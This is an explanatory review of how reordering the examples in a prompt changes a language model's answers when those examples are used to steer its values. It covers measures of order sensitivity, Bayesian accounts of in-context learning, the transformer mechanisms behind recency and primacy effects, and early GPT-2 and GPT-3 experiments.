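# Order sensitivity of examples used to steer a language model's values

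## Steering values with examples, and what it means for order to matter

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions, and chat products use the resulting instruction-tuned model. Users can change the answers of either kind of model without more training by putting worked examples in the prompt. This works for translation and arithmetic and, up to a point, for values. For example, a few answers that defer to tradition can make a model's next answer more deferential. But the same examples in a different order can produce a different answer.

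### In-context learning

In in-context learning, a model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same. The term goes back to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate the idea with translation in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*. The prompt pairs "Happy New Year" with "Bonne année", then gives "Thank you" with a blank for the French, which the model fills in. If the next prompt leaves out the pair, the model behaves as it did before.

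Each worked pair is called a demonstration or an example. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of them, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens to hundreds. Zhou and colleagues write the demonstrations as D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where each x is a question and each y its answer, and the model's output for a new question q as F(D, q). The curly brackets denote a set, which has no order, but the examples in a prompt must appear in some order because text is sequential.

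### Steering by example

Value steering means moving a model's answers towards a chosen value, moral view or culture. To do it by example, the steerer writes questions with answers that express the value and puts the real question after them. The three invented examples below favour tradition over personal choice.

| Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding | Leila's parents want a traditional wedding. She would prefer a registry office. Should she have the traditional wedding? | Yes |
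| Funeral | A father asked for the full funeral rites of his village. His son finds them empty. Should the son hold them? | Yes |
| Farm | Ana's family has worked the same farm for five generations. She wants to sell it and travel. Should she sell? | No |

The new question comes after these examples. Omar's family expects him to take over its bakery, but he wants to train as a nurse. Should he take over the bakery? Anyone who picked up the pattern would answer "Yes".

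Suppose the examples are reordered as farm, funeral, wedding. The questions and answers are the same and all three still favour tradition, so if they are evidence of what the steerer wants, that evidence has not changed. But the answer nearest Omar's question has changed from "No" to "Yes". Some models have a recency bias: they give more weight to demonstrations nearer the end of the prompt. Such a model might lean towards "No" in the original order, which for Omar's question is the answer in favour of nursing school.

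Researchers have used prompts much like this one. Choenni and Shutova (2024), in *Self-Alignment*, turned questions from the World Values Survey, which records social and moral attitudes in dozens of countries, into sentences with a gap, such as one stating whether religion is important or unimportant "to me". They put five of these sentences in the prompt, each completed with the majority answer of the country they were steering towards. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, used two, four or eight short scenes, each with a possible action and a decision to take it or not. They took their target values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes tradition and self-direction.

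Other papers steer a model towards a persona, a stable set of traits and opinions that its answers express. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) did this with three statements, each followed by a yes or no answer to whether the model would say something like it. In a many-shot setting, *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) gave models 50 to 200 statements that one survey respondent had endorsed, and asked the models to predict that person's other answers.

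Steering with examples is attractive mainly because it needs less data and computing than training. The usual ways of aligning a model need large sets of human preferences and a lot of computing, as Choenni and Shutova point out, which makes a separately trained model for every culture impractical. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, also object that values fixed in the weights cannot adapt to the people in a conversation or to the norms that apply there. A prompt can hold Romanian majority answers for one user and Korean ones for the next. It can also hold a single user's preferences, as in the few-shot method of *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats cultural alignment and personalization as two ways of using context to steer a model towards a particular perspective.

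Choenni and Shutova state that steering with examples requires the model to have already learned which values tend to go together. An example about funerals can help with a question about careers only if the model links the two.

Examples are one of several ways to steer:

- An instruction names the value outright, as when Abbo and Belpaeme ask for a short response in line with a given value.
- A persona description says who is supposed to be answering; a close relative is the country-conditioned prompting that *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models.
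- Activation steering leaves the prompt alone and adds a vector to the model's internal state while it computes an answer, a technique that *VISPA* (2026) applies to values and that *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to shift a model's position on a map of cultures.

In practice, people combine instructions and examples. Chen and Shen put their examples after a definition of the target value, so their prompts use both. A prompt with a single instruction has nothing to reorder, but anyone who writes a prompt with two or more examples has to put them in some order, and usually does so without thinking about it.

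### Order, selection and format

Order sensitivity means that a model's output changes when the same demonstrations are reordered. Selection sensitivity means that the output changes when different demonstrations are used, such as a question about a family name instead of the one about the farm. Format sensitivity means that the output changes when the layout or wording changes but the meaning doesn't, such as when "Yes" becomes "(A) Yes" or the whole block of examples moves. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) study the effect of moving an unchanged block of examples to different positions in the prompt, including after the question.

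The effects of order and selection are easy to confuse in an experiment, because changing the examples normally changes their order too. To separate them, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, draw ten sets of examples and sort each set alphabetically into a default order (by label first, where the task has labels). They then apply the same ten shuffles to every set, which gives a grid of a hundred scores with a row for each set and a column for each shuffle. Order sensitivity is the spread of scores along a row, and selection sensitivity is the spread down a column.

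### Three measures of order sensitivity

All of this requires a score, which in value steering is usually the share of test questions on which the model gives the intended answer. Steerability is how far answers move towards the target, measured by comparing scores with and without the examples. Choenni and Shutova express it as the percentage reduction in error. If 60% of a model's responses to a question miss the target without examples and 15% miss it with them, the reduction is (60 − 15) / 60, or 75%. Each order of the examples has its own score and therefore its own steerability.

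Suppose a researcher tries P orders on N questions, and let aⱼ be the score under order j and ā the average of those scores. The most common measure is the standard deviation across orders:

σ = √[ (1/P) Σⱼ (aⱼ − ā)² ]

Scores of 70%, 80% and 90% give a σ of about 8 percentage points. Li and colleagues compute σ for each set of examples and average the results.

The flip rate is the share of test questions whose answer changes between two orders:

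F = (number of questions with a changed answer) / N

Cobbina and Zhou use the same fraction to compare two placements of the example block, and *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) uses it to compare two orders of the answer options. A flip is obvious when answers are yes or no, but free text requires a rule. Cobbina and Zhou count a free-text answer as changed when its word overlap with a reference text shifts by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

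The worst-order score is what remains when the order is as unhelpful as possible. It comes in two versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean. The milder version takes the single order with the lowest total, W = minⱼ aⱼ. The harsher version picks the worst order separately for each question:

W′ = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score on question i under order j, which is 1 or 0 for a yes/no answer. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes the minimum for each question and compares it with the average over all orders. It considers an attacker who deliberately rearranges the examples and can choose a new order for each question. The milder version seems more natural for a steerer who chooses one order and keeps it.

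These measures can disagree badly. Take 100 yes/no questions and two orders, with results as follows.

| Intended answer given under | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both orders | 70 |
| The original order only | 10 |
| The rearranged order only | 10 |
| Neither order | 10 |

Each order scores 80 out of 100, so the standard deviation and the gap between the best and worst orders are both zero. Yet 20 answers have changed, a flip rate of 20%, and W′ is only 70%. Someone steering the model who looked only at the totals would conclude that order makes no difference, but one user in five would get a different answer depending on an order that nobody chose deliberately. The same problem applies to a seemingly reassuring result from Choenni and Shutova, whose examples improved alignment on 73% of questions both before and after shuffling. The matching totals don't show whether the same questions improved.

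Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, work out how the score and the flip rate constrain each other. They study the order of answer options, but the arithmetic also applies to the order of examples. Scores under two orders can differ by at most the flip rate, since a question with an unchanged answer contributes equally to both. A low flip rate therefore guarantees similar scores, but the flip rate can still be substantial when the scores are similar. The scores also limit the flip rate, because a question whose answer changes must miss the target under at least one order. If two orders each score 80% on 100 questions, they have 20 misses each and can differ on at most 40 answers. This limit rises quickly with more orders. Five orders at 80% produce 100 misses in total, enough for every question to change its answer at some point.

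The standard deviation can also hide how poorly the worst order scores. If nine orders score 80% and one scores 50%, the mean is 77% and the standard deviation is 9 points. If five orders score 68% and five score 86%, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the worst order scores 68% instead of 50%.

Many models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, which affects any flip rate. Choenni and Shutova therefore collected ten responses to each prompt. Setting the randomness to zero does not always remove this variation, so a fair test also repeats the prompt with the order unchanged. Ok and colleagues did this with three recent closed models and found that, for two of them, repeating the prompt changed answers about as often as reordering the options did.

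The other complication is that reordering the demonstrations can bring an answer close to flipping without flipping it. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.95 under one order and 0.55 under another. The answer is "Yes" both times, so the flip rate is zero, but the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other) fall from 2.9 to 0.2. A permutation-invariant model would give exactly the same output probabilities for every order of the demonstrations, which is a much stronger property than a flip rate of zero on the orders tested.

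### How many orders there are

Three examples can be arranged in six orders, because any of the three can come first and either of the remaining two can come second. In general, n examples have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, so five examples have 120 and eight have 40,320. Running every order of eight examples on 100 questions would take about four million calls to the model.

Testing every order is therefore practical only for small prompts. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (2025) tests all six orders of three examples, and Chen and colleagues search exhaustively with up to six examples, or up to 720 orders per question. With more examples, researchers sample from the possible orders. Li and colleagues used between 8 and 28 examples in the grid and tried ten random orders of each set, though 28 examples have roughly 3 × 10²⁹ possible orders. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) uses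 five random orders.

Ten random orders give a rough but usable estimate of the standard deviation, and the average flip rate between random pairs is also fairly easy to estimate. The worst-order score is harder to estimate, because the lowest score in a sample can never be below the true minimum and is usually above it. If one order in a hundred is disastrous, ten random draws will miss all the disastrous ones about 90% of the time. When a paper samples orders, the true worst case is therefore at least as bad as the one it reports.

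### Why values are a harder case than arithmetic

In value steering, the right answer depends on what the steerer intends. By contrast, if reordering a prompt makes a model answer 54 to "What is 7 times 8?", the model is wrong, because the answer is 56 regardless of who asks or what the examples were. Choi and Li score a model by how well it matches the chosen persona, so agreeing that one treats people coldly is an error when the target is agreeableness but would be correct for a colder target. Choenni and Shutova treat a country's majority answer as the correct one, so the correct answer can differ between countries.

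This makes errors hard to notice. "Omar should train as a nurse" is a sensible, fluent reply that many people would endorse. A user who reads it can't tell that the steerer wanted the opposite, or that putting the farm example last decided the answer. The steerer may not notice either, because people steer by example to avoid writing out the answer to every future question, and most of those questions have no answer key.

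Even when a question about values has an answer key, the key is cruder than one for arithmetic. A key based on the majority answer doesn't distinguish a country split 51 to 49 from one that is nearly unanimous. People's priorities also shift with the situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that, averaged across cultures, participants put conformity ahead of self-direction on questions of law and social justice, but self-direction well ahead of conformity on personal life choices. An apparent steering error on Omar's question might therefore be a fault in the key. Steering one value can also change others that nobody was checking, and Chen and Shen built their framework to measure these effects.

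The flip rate is unusually useful here because a researcher can count changed answers without deciding which were right. But Ok and colleagues warn that a stable answer is not necessarily correct, and this warning applies even more to values. A model that recommends nursing school to Omar under all six orders of the three examples has a flip rate of zero, even though the steering failed every time.

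## Theory: why order should not matter, and why it does

### Why independent examples have no order

Suppose that a model's answers to questions like Omar's can come either from a traditional persona, c, or from some other persona, c′. The examples in the prompt are evidence about which of the two the steerer wants. Under Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds on c by its likelihood ratio, the probability of that example under c divided by its probability under c′. Writing eᵢ for a whole example, question and answer together:

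p(c | e₁, …, eₙ) / p(c′ | e₁, …, eₙ) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × ∏ᵢ [p(eᵢ | c) / p(eᵢ | c′)]

The formula assumes that the examples are independent given the persona. Once we know that the traditional persona is answering, its answer about the wedding does not help us predict its answer about the funeral.

Here are invented probabilities for the three examples.

| Example | Probability of the answer under c | Probability under c′ | Likelihood ratio |
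|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Funeral | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Farm | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

If c starts with a probability of 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9. The three ratios multiply to 9, so after all three examples the odds are 1 to 1 and the probability is 0.5. The probability after each example is 0.18, 0.40 and 0.50. In the reverse order, it is 0.14, 0.33 and 0.50. The intermediate values differ, but the final one must be the same because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

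Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

The strength sᵢ of an example is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A sum has no order either.

Statisticians call a sequence of observations exchangeable if it has the same probability in every order. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, but a run of heads still makes another head more likely, because it is evidence about the bias. De Finetti's theorem says that, under mild conditions, every exchangeable sequence behaves as if something had first picked a hidden parameter and then generated the observations independently given that parameter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the theorem to argue that a model is in effect doing Bayesian inference about a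 hidden parameter if and only if it treats independent examples as exchangeable, so that their order does not affect its predictions.

The ideal of order-independence applies only where order carries no information. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes orders that leave the task unchanged from orders that are part of it, as in a chronology or a chain of reasoning. Someone who lists a person's opinions from oldest to newest may want the newest to count for more. The wedding, funeral and farm examples have no such sequence, so any effect of their order is an error.

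### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model can learn something like Bayes' rule from predicting ordinary text, without anyone programming it in. In their mathematical setting, each training document has a hidden concept that governs which words tend to follow which. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

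The same inference can work on a prompt. If the prompt gives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the concept that best explains the examples also supplies the answer, "Polish". Formally, the prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each of them:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

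As examples accumulate, the weight should concentrate on the concept they share. If that concept is a persona, this is an account of how examples steer a model.

Real biographies, however, don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so a prompt made of examples contains joins that are very rare in the training text. The examples are therefore not independent under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues make assumptions about the separator between examples, such as a line break, which let them split the likelihood of the prompt into a product over examples, with a bounded error for each one. They prove that the most likely answer converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins remove.

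That result implies that order stops affecting the most likely answer in the limit of many examples, but it does not apply to a prompt with four. Even perfect inference under this theory is only approximately independent of order, because reordering the examples changes the joins between them.

Xie and colleagues generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five hidden concepts, trained small models on it, and tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples. For a four-layer transformer, accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. The researchers had built the training text to fit their theory, so messy data can't explain the differences. But the theory also assumes a model that matches its training distribution exactly, and a trained model only comes close. The experiment doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the joins between examples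 and how much from the imperfect fit.

### Do models meet the ideal?

Falck and colleagues tested larger models through a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given n observations, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

Their example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 and estimates the drug's effect from the whole set. The generated results contain no new information, so on average they should not shift the model's forecast. If they do, the model is treating its own output as evidence. It also should not matter whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

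To look for drift, Falck and colleagues had models repeatedly continue sequences of coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or short patient records, and compared the continuations with those of a proper Bayesian predictor. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, continuations of 25 flips mostly stayed within the expected range, although GPT-4's left it for two of the three coins. Continuations of 100 flips left it more often. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the property in the main test. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian reference.

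These results rule out exact Bayesian inference for those models, but they are indirect evidence about order, because the test looks for drift in a model's own continuations and never reshuffles a fixed set of demonstrations. Small errors also build up, so a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so somewhere in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. To limit this, Falck and colleagues kept the continuations short and removed outliers. Even so, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) takes the failure as a warning for social scientists who use models as stand-ins for people, since a simulated respondent without coherent probabilities has no stable opinion to measure.

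Other coin-flip experiments provide more support for the Bayesian account. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of their errors come from poor starting assumptions. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips, one per turn, and compared each forecast with the Bayesian one. After six heads in eight flips, for example, the Bayesian forecast would be (6 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 70%. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

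Chlon and colleagues give the most direct reply to Falck and colleagues. They accept that order sensitivity rules out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much it worsens predictions. They measure this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. They prove that the expected loss from using one arbitrary order equals the loss from averaging the predictions over all orders plus an extra amount that is zero only if order makes no difference.

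By this measure the added loss is small. After 256 observations of a two-valued sequence, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian forecast's, and the 14B model's was 0.011 higher. Both figures include a small correction that keeps any probability from being zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, averaging over 16 orders of eight demonstrations reduced the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212.

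A low average loss is less reassuring to someone who is steering values. Chlon and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far predictions can differ between orders at a given loss. For a loss of 0.020 bits, the bound allows a typical (root-mean-square) difference of up to 17 percentage points between two orders. The actual difference may be smaller, but 17 points is enough to change a yes/no answer that starts near 50%.

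### The belief dynamics model

The theory so far says nothing about how many examples it takes to bring out a persona. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an equation for this. It covers steering by example and activation steering together. By "belief" they mean the probability that a language model gives to a target persona c as against its complement c′, which they read off from how probable it makes the answer that fits the persona. If o is the odds on c:

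log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

p(c | prompt) = o / (1 + o)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of examples in the prompt, all of which fit the target persona |
| m | Steering magnitude, the multiple of a steering vector added to the internal state (0 when there is no activation steering) |
| a | Change in log-odds for each unit of m |
| b | Prior log-odds, with no examples and no activation steering |
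| γ | Scale of the evidence from examples |
| α | Discount exponent: at 0 every example adds the same amount, and at higher values each additional example adds less |

The first two terms come from a common assumption in interpretability research that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. If so, moving the state a fixed distance in that direction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat activation steering as a change to the prior.

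The derivation of the third term starts from Bayes' rule. Every example fits c and none fits c′, so if each mismatch counts equally, the evidence for c should grow in proportion to N. In practice, models learn more slowly. Earlier studies found that the information a model gains from the nth example falls roughly as 1/n^α. Summing these gains over N examples gives a total that grows as N^(1−α), and γ absorbs the constants.

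The probability reaches 0.5 when the log-odds are zero, which happens at the transition point:

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no activation steering, the transition point is 3², or nine examples. The probability of the persona's answer is 0.05 with no examples, 0.27 with four, 0.50 with nine, 0.73 with 16 and 0.95 with 36. A steering vector that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the transition point to four examples.

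Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, using five sets of questions about personas. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 items asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half the items and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

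The team varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 in 25 steps and tested 29 steering magnitudes. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random question to answer, and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona. They then fitted four parameters, a, b, γ and α, to the 725 averages for each persona.

They tested the equation by repeatedly fitting it with a few neighbouring steering magnitudes left out, then predicting the language model's probabilities at those magnitudes. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. Predicted and observed transition points correlated at r = 0.97.

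The equation did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The 70B model began to match the personas after only a few examples. For traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. The equation fails at large steering magnitudes, where the answers fell back towards 50% even in prompts with many examples.

This is impressive for four parameters, but the check was easier than it sounds. The team held out steering magnitudes but never numbers of examples, so the fit always included data for every N it had to predict. The test shows that the equation can interpolate between steering magnitudes, but not that a curve fitted on prompts of up to 16 examples could predict what happens at 64.

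The bigger limitation for the question of order is that the equation represents the examples only by their number, N. N is the same whether the farm comes first or last, and the discount α applies to the total rather than to any particular position. Averaging also hides any effect of order. A mean probability of 0.5 could come from 100 sequences that each gave 0.5, or from 50 that gave almost 1 and 50 that gave almost 0. In the second case, the transition would look smooth on a graph, but any single user would get a confident answer either way. Bigelow and colleagues note that their equation fits averages better than raw data. A correlation of 0.98 with averages is therefore compatible with almost any amount of order sensitivity.

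### Where order enters the computation

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector by adding a weighted mix of information from other tokens. In a causal language model, a mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so information flows only forward through the text.

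When the three examples are in the order wedding, funeral, farm, the model computes its vectors for the wedding without any information from the funeral or the farm, while its vectors for the farm can include information from both of the others. In the reverse order, the wedding's vectors can include information from the other two examples and the farm's cannot. Omar's question comes last in either order, so the model can use all three examples when processing it, but their vectors are different. The strength of an example can therefore depend on what came before it, whereas Bayes' rule adds up fixed strengths.

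Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, measured how much a model's internal representation of an example changes with its position. They moved one of ten examples step by step from first place to last and compared the final-layer vectors of one of its tokens at different positions. In Llama-2-7B, the similarity fell as low as 0.55, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The vector from first place differed most from the others. In Flan-T5-XL, a prefix language model, whose prompt tokens can all draw on one another, the similarity typically stayed above 0.90.

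The second source of order effects is position encoding. Without a mask or position information, attention ignores the order of tokens, so designers add information about each token's position or the distance between tokens. A model needs this to distinguish "the son disobeyed the father" from "the father disobeyed the son". But the same information also encodes the order of the examples, such as the farm example being third of three.

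Chlon and colleagues isolated this signal in Qwen2.5-7B without changing the model's weights or the text of the prompt. They restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each demonstration, which preserved the word order within a demonstration but removed its place in the list. On a forecasting task with 16 examples, the variance of predictions across orders fell about 21-fold, and the loss rose slightly. On a second task, where the first example was the relevant one, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A model uses the same mechanism for order that matters and order that doesn't, so it is hard to remove sensitivity to one without removing sensitivity to the other.

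They conclude that position encoding, not the transformer design as such, causes the problem. That seems too strong for causal models. Order effects vanished when they trained small transformers from scratch without position encoding, but they had designed those models to be indifferent to order once the encoding was gone. A causal mask can convey order without position encoding. In the first layer, a token mixes information from everything before it. From the second layer on, the vectors it draws on already depend on the tokens that preceded them.

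### First and last place

To find which positions in a prompt matter most, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, compared the final-layer vectors of the prompt's last token, from which a model computes its next word. Five demonstrations can be ordered in 120 ways, so each question gave 120 vectors, and these formed clusters. Prompts with the same first demonstration tended to have similar vectors, as did prompts with the same last demonstration, though usually less strongly. The pattern appeared in several model families and on tasks from sentiment classification to reversing strings of letters. The researchers also measured how much a small change to each part of the prompt would alter the vector, and found that the beginning and end had the most influence and the middle had the least.

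To find out why the beginning and end of a text have extra influence, one study trained small transformers with and without a causal mask and with and without position encoding. The beginning had extra influence only in the models with a causal mask. Without the mask, the end still had extra influence under one type of position encoding, but not under two others.

The beginning of a prompt has a strong influence because every later token can draw on the first one, both directly and through the tokens in between, while the first token can't draw on any others. Pham and colleagues formalise this by proving that, under idealised conditions, repeated attention pulls all the vectors in a text towards a single point, and that with a causal mask, two prompts that begin with the same token end up at the same point.

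The proof is about the first token, though, not the first demonstration. If every prompt opens with the same instruction, as most steering prompts do, the first token is the same whatever order the demonstrations are in, and the theorem would imply that order has no effect. Real models have a limited number of layers and don't meet the theorem's idealised conditions, so the proof is best read as describing one tendency among several.

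Recency bias has the opposite effect. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) studied how models learn pairings from examples, such as which sport goes with which name. A model could fail to give the paired answer because it relied on prior knowledge or because it copied from the wrong example. Kim attributes 72.7% of the failures to attention skewed towards recent examples, and none to prior knowledge competing directly for the output. If value steering fails in the same way, a model that gets Omar's question wrong would be repeating the "No" from the farm example, not reverting to its own default view. However, Kim tested nine small models that are now old, and pairing a name with a sport is much simpler than pairing a dilemma with a value.

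Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, describe recency mathematically. Before each new observation, their predictor shrinks the evidence it has already gathered by a factor d. In log-odds, with L for the running total and s for the strength of the new observation:

Lₜ = d·Lₜ₋₁ + sₜ

When d = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. When d = 0.9, an observation five places back has 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its original weight. Zhang and colleagues fitted d to the forecasts of three small models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The fitted value was always below 1, and it was lower in the instruction-tuned versions. That matters for value steering, which people mostly do with instruction-tuned models. But halfway through each sequence, the die began to favour a different face. Discounting old evidence is sensible after such a change, so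 some of the discounting may be a reasonable response to the task. A test with a die that stayed the same would be better evidence about demonstrations.

The findings about first and last place do not necessarily conflict. Pham and colleagues measured how much a position influences the model's internal state, not how far an example in that position pulls the answer towards its own label. Inferring influence directly from attention weights is also risky. Gupta and colleagues found that the size of attention weights had a negligible effect on Bayesian updating. Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that the two are unconnected, but report a strong correlation between them for Llama-3.1-8B. The safest conclusion is that positions differ in influence and that the pattern varies between models.

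### When a change of order changes the answer

A simple illustration shows what unequal weights do. It keeps the sum from Bayes' rule but multiplies the strength of each example by a weight, w, for its position:

log-odds = prior log-odds + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Suppose there are four examples, three with a strength of 0.5 and one with a strength of 2. The position weights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, which represent a recency bias. All these numbers are invented.

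If the strong example comes last, it contributes 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 and the other three contribute 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 1) = 1.125, for a total of 3.625. If it comes first, it contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the others contribute 0.5 × (0.75 + 1 + 1.25) = 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Moving the strong example from first to last therefore adds 1.125 to the log-odds. How much this changes the answer depends on the prior.

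| Prior log-odds | Probability of the target answer, strong example last | Strong example first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| −3 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

With a prior of −3, the target answer is more likely in the first order and less likely in the second. With a prior of 0 it is more likely in both orders, and with a prior of −6 it is less likely in both. Moving the strong example from first place to last changes which answer is more likely only if the prior lies between −3.625 and −2.5.

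Order matters most near the transition point, where the evidence from the examples roughly cancels the prior, because the curve that converts log-odds into probability is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A small change in log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.05 at p = 0.95.

In this illustration, swapping two examples changes the log-odds by the difference between their strengths multiplied by the difference between their position weights. The swap therefore has no effect if the examples are equally strong or the positions have equal weight. Real models are more complicated, because causal attention can change an example's strength depending on its neighbours, and the weights may be high at both ends of the prompt.

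In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the transition point also depends on the prior, which differs from one question to the next. The same set of examples can be far past the transition on funerals and right at it on careers. When someone uses only a handful of examples to push a model away from its default, at least some questions are likely to fall in the steep part of the curve, and testing one easy question with the examples in two orders will not find them.

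## Experiments on tasks with right answers: changing the order or the choice of examples

Most of the evidence about order comes from tasks with right answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. These tasks have little to do with values, but researchers can count the errors a model makes on them. Experiments since 2021 show how order effects vary with model size, the number of examples and the type of task.

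### The first experiments on GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in the prompt and asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, to label new ones. They tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four reviews. Reordering could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Those figures come from a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters (weights). The full-sized model had 175 billion.

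Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to two biases. The first was recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model mostly answered "Negative". After three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative". The second was majority-label bias, a tendency to repeat the most common answer in the prompt. In the prompt about Omar's bakery, with the examples in the order wedding, funeral, farm, recency bias would favor "No", the last answer, while majority-label bias would favor "Yes", the more common one.

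Both biases also appeared when the model completed facts, such as where a person was born. With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the example answers, though only 24.7% should have. It repeated the answers from the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often, and those from the third and fourth about 14 and 16 points too often.

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases typically shifted all of the model's answers in one direction. With one prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive. When they raised the probability required to label a review positive from the usual 0.5 to 0.68, accuracy rose to 94%. The model could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, but the prompt had in effect added about 0.75 to the log-odds of "Positive" every time. This fault would be harder to spot in value steering, because a model that leans towards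 tradition on every question may look well steered.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, extended the test to eleven classification tasks, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. For most models and tasks they used five sets of four examples and all 24 orders of each, but cost limited them to two sets and 12 orders for the largest GPT-3. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the failing prompts made the model give one label far too often, which fits the biases Zhao and colleagues had found.

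An order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by score on the two sizes of GPT-3, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.05. They also compared the six possible ways to order two positive and two negative labels, and the best one varied between models with no visible pattern.

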